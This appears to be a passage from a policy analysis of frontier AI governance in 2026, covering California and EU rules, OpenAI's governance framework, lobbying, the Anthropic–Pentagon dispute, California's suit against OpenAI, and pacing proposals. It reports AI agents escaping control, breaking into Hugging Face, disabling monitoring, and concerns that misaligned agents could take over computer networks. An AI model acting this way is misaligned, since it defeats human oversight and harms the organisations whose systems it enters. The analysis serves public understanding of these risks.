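Amodei had changed position too. Until early 2026 Anthropic mostly supported disclosure laws, because Amodei thought nobody yet knew enough about the risks to write good detailed rules. Anthropic's Mythos model changed his view by showing how dangerous AI hacking could be. Two rivals gave similar reasons within three months of each other, which makes OpenAI's explanation more believable, although both companies faced the same public pressure.

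Federal law has changed much more slowly than the labs' positions. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that members of the current Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October 2026, about half of them meant to reduce harms. Lehane had urged Congress to pass a frontier safety law before it adjourned, but in October federal oversight of new models still relied largely on voluntary testing.

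### What California and the EU require

SB 53, officially the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. The EU's AI Act is binding, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way to comply with it. Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code, safety chapter |
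|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations |
| Standing duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Write a framework, follow it and give it to the AI Office |
| Before a release | Publish a report on the model | Send a detailed report to the AI Office |
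| Outside evaluators | Disclose how far they took part | Use them, with some exceptions |
| Incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's law lets each lab choose its own safeguards, and a lab breaks the law if it hides them, lies about them or fails to apply them. The law is easy to keep up to date because its requirements change whenever the labs change their practices. But it doesn't specify how safe a model must be, so a lab with weak safeguards can comply by following them faithfully.

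The European code lets officials check more. A lab has to decide in advance how much risk it will accept, then show the AI Office that a model stays within that limit. The fines can also be much larger. For a lab with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% fine would be $600 million, while California's largest fine is $1 million.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations under both sets of rules. OpenAI still uses its Preparedness Framework to manage the most serious risks.

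The Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The Frontier Governance Framework's definition includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. A cyberattack that shut down a regional power grid and cost $5 billion but killed no one would meet only the second definition.

California's law also counts an incident that seriously injures more than 50 people. OpenAI's definition mentions only deaths and property losses, so it may not cover a chemical attack that kills ten people and puts 200 in hospital. OpenAI introduces these examples with the word "including" and may well mean to cover injuries too, but it should state that in a document written to satisfy the law.

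The law also led OpenAI to take up persuasion again, a risk it had dropped from its Preparedness Framework. The European code requires labs to assess "harmful manipulation", such as the use of a model to interfere in elections. OpenAI now lists manipulation alongside hacking, weapons and loss of control. It describes three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, and the top tier for hacking repeats the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold almost word for word. It has no working tiers for manipulation yet and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

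The framework's biggest gap is in its coverage of models that OpenAI hasn't released. It applies to models that customers can use and "in some cases" to models that staff use, if there is a risk that those models could get around oversight. The unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in therefore probably fell outside most of the framework.

OpenAI also promises less outside checking than the European code requires. It says it "may solicit" help from independent experts, while the code generally calls for outside evaluation of a new model. The public document is only a summary of what OpenAI gives the EU, so the full version may be stricter.

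### Lobbying

US companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government every quarter. Issue One's *Big Tech Spends Millions to Buy Influence in Washington* gives these figures for April to June 2026:

| Company | Federal lobbying, second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | Nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | About $3 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
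| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |

Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists. In the third quarter of 2026 they spent about $7.5 million on lobbying, 22% more than in the second, according to POGO. That increase implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same companies total only $4.4 million, so the two groups probably counted different filings. Both found that spending had risen, though Meta alone still reported $5.9 million for the third quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

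Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). It lobbied on subjects including AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reports that in the first quarter Anthropic also listed defence procurement and "acceptable use policy", which were at the centre of a dispute with the Pentagon, while OpenAI discussed copyright, cybersecurity and computing infrastructure. These disclosures list the subject of a meeting but don't show whether a lobbyist asked for a stronger or weaker safety rule.

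### Campaign money

The larger sums went to super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the launch of one called Leading the Future, with $100 million in funding. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support AI-friendly politicians of both parties and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back.

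By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future had raised $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which uses federal election records. Almost all of it came from four people. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each. Brockman is OpenAI's president, and politicians may not distinguish his donation from the company's money, though the records list it as personal.

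Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation, according to *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026). That is about 20 times what it spent on federal lobbying in the second quarter. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

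The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising an analysis by The Intercept, reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Earle attributes about $10 million of this spending to groups linked to Anthropic, which would leave roughly $11 million on the other side. A group that OpenAI's president had helped to fund attacked Bores, who lost in June. Less than three months later, OpenAI was citing its support for the RAISE Act as evidence that it wanted regulation.

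The money had less effect in November. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by AI or cryptocurrency groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a result the day after the election. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. Much of that was probably cryptocurrency money, because The Intercept had found in late October that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general election races. Still, most Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Large donations didn't reliably decide who won, but they may frighten a legislator who is thinking about sponsoring a bill.

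### Selling to the government

Labs want government customers partly for the money and partly because other buyers may trust a product that federal agencies use. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic also offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, a price clearly meant to win users.

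Government buyers don't seem to have demanded much alignment work. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for federal work in early August 2026, only weeks after the company disclosed the break-in. Agencies got them through a version of ChatGPT approved under FedRAMP, the federal programme that checks whether cloud services protect the government's data. A supplier could pass those checks with a model that exceeds its instructions. If OpenAI paid for alignment mainly to win federal contracts, the buyers weren't checking very closely for what it paid for.

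### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab can even lose government business over its safety limits. In early 2026 it argued with the Pentagon over which uses of Claude it would allow in classified work. Amodei refused to drop its restrictions because of concerns about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. In February, Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply models for classified work, which Altman said contained similar limits.

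The Pentagon's position has some merit. A military that relies on a supplier's model needs to know the model will work in an emergency, and voters don't elect the people who write Anthropic's usage policy. But a customer who dislikes a supplier's terms can normally buy elsewhere. The designation went much further than switching suppliers, and the White House also ordered other federal agencies to stop using Claude.

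Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different legal powers. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government's actions were "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the Pentagon may still choose another supplier. Under the ruling, it can't order every agency to cut ties with Anthropic or forbid military contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

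A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Claude in Defense Department work. Together, the rulings seem to mean that an aircraft manufacturer can use Claude to schedule maintenance for an airline, but not to design a fighter for the Pentagon.

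Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work. This argument is awkward for anyone who sells alignment, because the techniques that make a model refuse to help a terrorist could also make it refuse a general's order. A customer who disagrees with the developer's values may therefore see good alignment as a defect. But the ruling concerns what Anthropic might do, and the ability to shape a model isn't evidence of a plan to sabotage it.

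On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision would put American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

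Anthropic kept its limits after losing a very large government buyer, which is fairly strong evidence that it doesn't set them just to please such buyers. The limits may still have helped it commercially, if other customers or prospective employees admired the refusal. The dispute also shows other labs how expensive a refusal can be.

### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation over the Hugging Face break-in. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

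The suit rests mainly on two legal grounds that predate the state's new AI law (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). The first is the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta says OpenAI misled the public about its safety. According to the complaint, the company told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly.

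How much that gap matters depends on what the other incidents were and what OpenAI had promised. If most of them involved an agent reading a file it shouldn't have, leaving them out of a public report may not have misled anyone. But if several resembled the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's public account was seriously incomplete.

The second ground is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares, such as when a factory pollutes a river. Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. But the break-in itself did limited harm. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, and OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. The state therefore has to persuade the court that a danger to everyone already exists, even though there are few known victims.

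*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major lab has identified. This is a weak defence, because a company isn't excused by others having the same problem. OpenAI would have a stronger defence if it could show that its precautions were normal for the industry and that nobody knew of better ones. It also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since the attack.

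Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. The state is also seeking $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. Each defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both, or $2.5 billion if it instead counted every misled customer and there were a million of them. The order to change could matter more than either sum, since a judge might end up supervising how OpenAI tests its models.

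OpenAI's first safety measures after the break-in came months before the suit, so the suit can't explain them. Fear of being sued might explain some of them, and Bonta's office had announced its investigation by September. Lawsuits can also discourage openness. Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its agents had disabled monitoring and were becoming harder to supervise, which might lead a cautious lawyer to advise the company to publish less. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too few incidents, so publishing less would be legally risky too.

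### Does safety talk serve the big labs?

Critics who call AI regulation regulatory capture usually argue that the leading labs shape the rules and that these rules burden smaller rivals more than the labs themselves. They conclude that talk of danger is a way to protect the labs' market. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat whom Earle quotes, says companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors".

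The first premise is largely true. California's SB 53 requires labs to publish the kind of framework they had invented themselves, and Anthropic has written a draft of its own testing law. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture such rules because they are the "father of the regulations". But the labs don't control lawmaking. SB 53 passed without the exemption OpenAI wanted, and the industry's candidates lost many of their races. The labs also want different things, which is why their money ended up on opposite sides of the Bores campaign.

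The second premise is weaker. OpenAI proposes that frontier safety rules apply only to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups or researchers far from the frontier. It also says the rules shouldn't become a way to restrict open-weight models. Under that plan, the rules would apply to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are one another's main competitors, but not to a small company building a chatbot for dentists.

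Compliance would still be harder for a company that has just passed the threshold than for a much larger one. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, that is 1% of revenue for a lab with $500 million and 0.025% for one with $20 billion. Amodei's proposal could create a higher barrier than SB 53, because a newcomer would need a qualified tester and might have to wait for approval, while an established lab would already know the testers and have other models to sell. These burdens are a good reason to design the rules carefully, but not to exempt a company whose model can break into a power grid.

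The conclusion wouldn't follow even if both premises were true. Large carmakers can afford crash tests more easily than small ones, but the tests still save lives. Whether a safety rule is justified depends on whether the danger is real and the rule reduces it, and AISI's tests of Astra are better evidence about that than a lab's motives.

OpenAI's record also doesn't fit the argument well. SB 1047 exempted small developers, so a lab that wanted to use regulation against them should have welcomed it. OpenAI opposed it and then tried to escape state rules altogether, which looks more like an attempt to avoid burdens on itself. In 2026 OpenAI accepted more regulation, but most of it matched what OpenAI already did or applied to others.

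That points to a different kind of capture, in which companies get weak rules or none. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasize some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy such as lobbying. The interviews show what experts think happens, but they don't measure how often companies change laws.

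Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", given Anthropic's $40 million. But Leading the Future had raised nearly twice that by March, so the most worrying kind of capture is one where the labs talk about danger and the law requires them to do little more than publish their plans.

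## Agreements to slow down together

If the law leaves the pace of AI development to the labs, each lab can slow down alone, as OpenAI did twice in 2026, or they can agree to slow down together. In September 2026 leaders of four of the largest labs said publicly that they favoured a slower pace. By early December they still hadn't agreed on a limit.

### What pacing means

Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance so that safeguards can keep up. Work on new models continues, but more slowly. A pause temporarily stops some kind of work, such as all training of models larger than today's. A ban makes the work illegal until lawmakers repeal it. When one firm delays a product or a training run, its rivals carry on as before.

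Suppose models would gain some dangerous ability in 12 months, and researchers need 18 months to learn how to monitor it. A six-month pause would give them enough time, but they would have only today's models to study during the pause. If labs instead worked at two-thirds speed for the full 18 months, researchers could try their methods on models that gradually became more capable. However, outsiders can tell more easily whether a lab has stopped than whether it has slowed by a third.

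### Why a lab might slow down only with others

In the race models, a lab that slows down alone loses ground and gains little safety. If every lab delays by three months, the gaps between them stay the same. A lab can therefore sincerely want a common limit and still refuse to adopt it alone. It can also want one for selfish reasons, because a common limit protects whoever is ahead and saves every lab money on computers.

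For such an agreement to work, the labs need a limit they can measure and a way to check that the others are keeping to it. They also need to know what happens if someone cheats, which could be a fine, the loss of access to chips, or everyone else speeding up again. In the race models of Fudenberg and Koh, firms hold back only if they can find out soon enough when a rival doesn't.

Competition law is another obstacle. American law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce, and safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous work. An agreement among AI labs not to build better models for a year could be ruled illegal for the same reason.

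Altman told employees in September that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work and try to coordinate with other labs, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development*. The article noted that an industry-wide agreement could face antitrust challenges. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption from antitrust laws "a ruse". Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before addressing safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

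A lab can take most safety measures on its own, such as admitting evaluators, publishing its test results and setting its own limits. A joint cap on capabilities is legally riskier, but a government could remove most of that risk by imposing the cap itself. The legal risk is therefore a decent argument for such a law, but it does little to justify inaction until one passes.

### The employees' statement and *An Alien Mind*

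In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 of them have signed. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

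The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is easier to support than an actual slowdown. They included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Pachocki and Mark Chen of OpenAI, and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, now chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing mechanisms for slowing down voluntarily, before the government got involved.

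In September, Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* went further than the July statement, which had left open whether anyone would have to slow down. He wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but that this wouldn't be enough. He wanted to turn the labs' own safety frameworks into widely mandated standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. A lab that couldn't make its models safe enough to meet them would have to stop development.

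### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing course. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, he had concluded from the Hugging Face break-in that a more capable group of equally misaligned agents could cause a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

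Amodei thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models misbehave in ways worth studying. He believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent it on alignment. This is a good answer to the common complaint that a slowdown only postpones the danger, but it depends on the labs moving people and computing power to safety work.

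His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each lab | Let outsiders verify its safety practices and commitments from inside |
| Democratic coordination | Labs in democracies, with their governments' help | Set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Agree on limits and find ways to verify them |

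Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. The evaluators come first because rivals have no reason to believe a promise to slow down if nobody can check it.

ABC News describes the global agreements Amodei has in mind, from easiest to hardest. Governments could start by banning a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It would be harder to persuade rival powers to have their models tested before anyone can use them, perhaps by an international standards organisation. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be hardest. Amodei compares this to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. His comparison leaves out the problem of verification, since missile silos are visible in satellite images and the speed at which a lab's software is improving is not.

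*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three other AI leaders backed Amodei's essay the day it appeared. The essay came out at 10 a.m. Washington time. An hour later Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI's parent company and had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, added his support at 7 p.m. but said "the details need working through". None of the three posts committed a company to a particular speed.

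### The limit set by China

Amodei accepts that democracies can't slow down indefinitely. Berkowitz quotes him as saying that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If American labs slowed down by more than that lead, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them.

The size of the lead therefore matters a lot. AISI estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability. Since many open-weight models are Chinese, this gives a rough idea of the lead. Suppose it is six months and Chinese labs keep going at full speed. If American labs drop to half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. Either way, American labs reach any given capability at most six months later than they otherwise would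 have.

That is well short of the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. To gain that much time, the United States would have to widen its lead or bring China into the agreement. He favours trying both, by restricting chip exports to China while negotiating with its government. Anthropic had already argued that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and shouldn't make it easier for China to catch up. But the two policies may conflict, because China has less reason to accept a limit that would keep it in second place.

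### The White House accord

On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*), so the accord isn't limited to systems that are smarter than people.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page accord in which the companies accept "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls the accord voluntary. The text refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the accord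 compulsory.

These measures all check how a company behaves, but none limits how fast it may develop AI. The accord does bring the labs closer to the first step of Amodei's plan, since auditors could one day verify that companies are keeping to a speed limit. Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start". David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to the president's leadership.

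The day also gave people some reason to doubt that companies can police themselves. Basu notes that while Altman was on stage presenting new products, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models first broke into other organisations' computers. Several of the products were meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

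### Talks after the accord

In October Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. In one of them, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", meaning it gets far enough ahead to destroy the chips its rivals depend on. This would end the race by force, and no rival or foreign government could be expected to sit by and wait for it. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon discover that pacing is hard and that getting every frontier lab to agree on how to do it is even harder.

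Governments made a little progress. In September the United States and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control". A hotline could help if an AI system escaped and attacked computers in both countries. But it doesn't limit what either country builds, so it doesn't yet allow American labs to slow down for longer.

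In his November essay, Amodei proposed an American law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and doesn't want compliance to protect a company that causes harm through carelessness, according to passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Without that protection, labs would have a reason to be careful even where the law set no exact limit.

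OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November, when Altman and Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. They want labs to agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. A lab would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before crossing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

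In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that ignored it. Those are most of the things an agreement needs, so OpenAI's post is better described as an invitation to negotiate.

No joint standard existed by early December, and there is little sign that frontier AI development as a whole had slowed. Eight days after Altman endorsed pacing, OpenAI halted its most advanced training for eleven days, and it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. It made those decisions because an agent had escaped and a model had failed its tests, and no agreement required them. Customers could buy GPT-6.2 Astra by 1 December. Amodei writes that Anthropic has taken first steps towards voluntarily following the rules it proposed. Neither company seems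 to have published figures showing that its models improved more slowly after September.

### What would count as slow?

Releasing models less often wouldn't necessarily slow AI progress. If a lab switches from releasing a model every two months to every four, but each new model is twice as large an improvement, capabilities grow just as quickly. A limit on the computing power used in training is easier to check, but labs keep finding ways to do more with the same chips.

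Pachocki suggested a different measure on 22 November, in a proposal quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). It is based on perplexity, which measures how well a pretrained model predicts text, with lower values being better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of about 2, which is the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

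According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on computer code that OpenAI had kept out of its training data. Models began solving open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76. Pachocki, the chief scientist, expects further major abilities to emerge at losses between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants labs to promise not to cross a first limit until they can monitor AI better, for example with a successor to reading the chain of thought.

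This measure doesn't require anyone to guess which dangerous ability will appear next, but it is hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two labs' models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 700. A lab that divides the document into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.70 per token, while one that divides it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.56 and appears to have gone far past the limit.

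Dividing the total by the number of characters would fix this, but the labs would also have to use the same test. According to The Rupture Brief, Kaplan pointed out on 4 December that each lab measures loss on its own private code. A trusted outside body could keep a secret set of documents and test every lab's models on it, so that the labs would not be evaluating their own models.

Kaplan's more serious objection is that if labs limited only pretraining, they could put the computing power they saved into reinforcement learning, which he thinks "may be a more dangerous path". Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference came from training that perplexity doesn't measure. Reinforcement learning also teaches models to pursue a goal through many steps, so a limit that encouraged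 more of it could make an incident like the Hugging Face break-in more likely. Pachocki did propose combining perplexity with "other measurements", and the agreement would depend on those at least as much as on perplexity.

### Is it sincere?

Sacks objected on the evening Amodei's essay came out, challenging OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

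The election part of the charge now looks weak, because OpenAI published both of its proposals for common limits after the midterm elections on 3 November. The challenge to slow down is harder to dismiss, because the labs have so far done much more to let outsiders watch them than to reduce their speed. They can fairly answer that a lab might refuse to slow down alone for the same reason that it wants a common rule, but a lab that never intended to slow down could give the same answer. Small unilateral sacrifices, such as OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1, are useful evidence because a lab that was only pretending to want a slowdown would be less likely to make them.

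Sacks was also inconsistent. He praised the accord as a success two weeks later, although nobody who signed it had agreed to slow down.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should set its own pace. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. In a summary of the argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he adds that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share offering, which took place that November. Karpf also thinks Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors fails, because banks listen to supervisors backed by government penalties, and METR has no such backing.

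Karpf is right about penalties, and Amodei partly concedes the point by calling for legislation. The conflict of interest is real too, so Anthropic shouldn't choose the measure or the level of a limit, but that doesn't settle whether a limit is a good idea. Mowshowitz makes the related criticism that Anthropic has to keep racing to lead by example from the front, which pushes its rivals to race as well.

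### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

Trump has resisted a slowdown, and the later steps of Amodei's plan can't happen without the US government. On the day of the accord, he promised not to "stifle" AI. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with him and argues that American restraint would help China, which isn't bound by it. Berkowitz likewise saw no equivalent movement in China that September.

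Amodei's limit is meant to answer this objection, because a country that gives up only part of its lead still has one. But the country may not be able to tell when to stop giving it up. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is in, how large it has to be and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. A country might be six months ahead in writing software but behind in building the factories and power stations that its armed forces need. If a small lead isn't decisive, the United States can safely give up more of it than Amodei thinks.

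Another reply is that Chinese labs might slow down too, even without signing anything. *America First*, a newsletter article, suggests that slowing American labs would probably slow progress in open models elsewhere, presumably because their developers learn from American research and products. If a third of Chinese progress came from following American labs, a slowdown at the leading American labs would eventually slow China too. The article admits that this is speculation. If it is right, American labs would also have a reason to publish less about their methods, which would make it harder for outsiders to check them.

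### What happened to the promises of 2023

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 provide some evidence of how well they keep such promises. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, signed up that July, and nine others joined later. The eight commitments included testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights, letting outsiders report flaws and helping people recognise AI-generated material.

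In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric to grade all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%.

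A company with a low score may still have kept its word. It may have protected its weights well but withheld the details because publishing them could help a thief. Companies earn high scores by describing their work, so those scores don't measure how well they did it. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they are meeting their commitments in a form that others can verify.

The results are discouraging for a voluntary agreement on pace. Slowing down is more like protecting model weights than publishing a report, because it is expensive and outsiders can't easily verify it. The accord's signatories have at least promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, which is easy to check. Those auditors could discover things a company would rather not publish, but they can't enforce a limit on pace until the labs agree on one.
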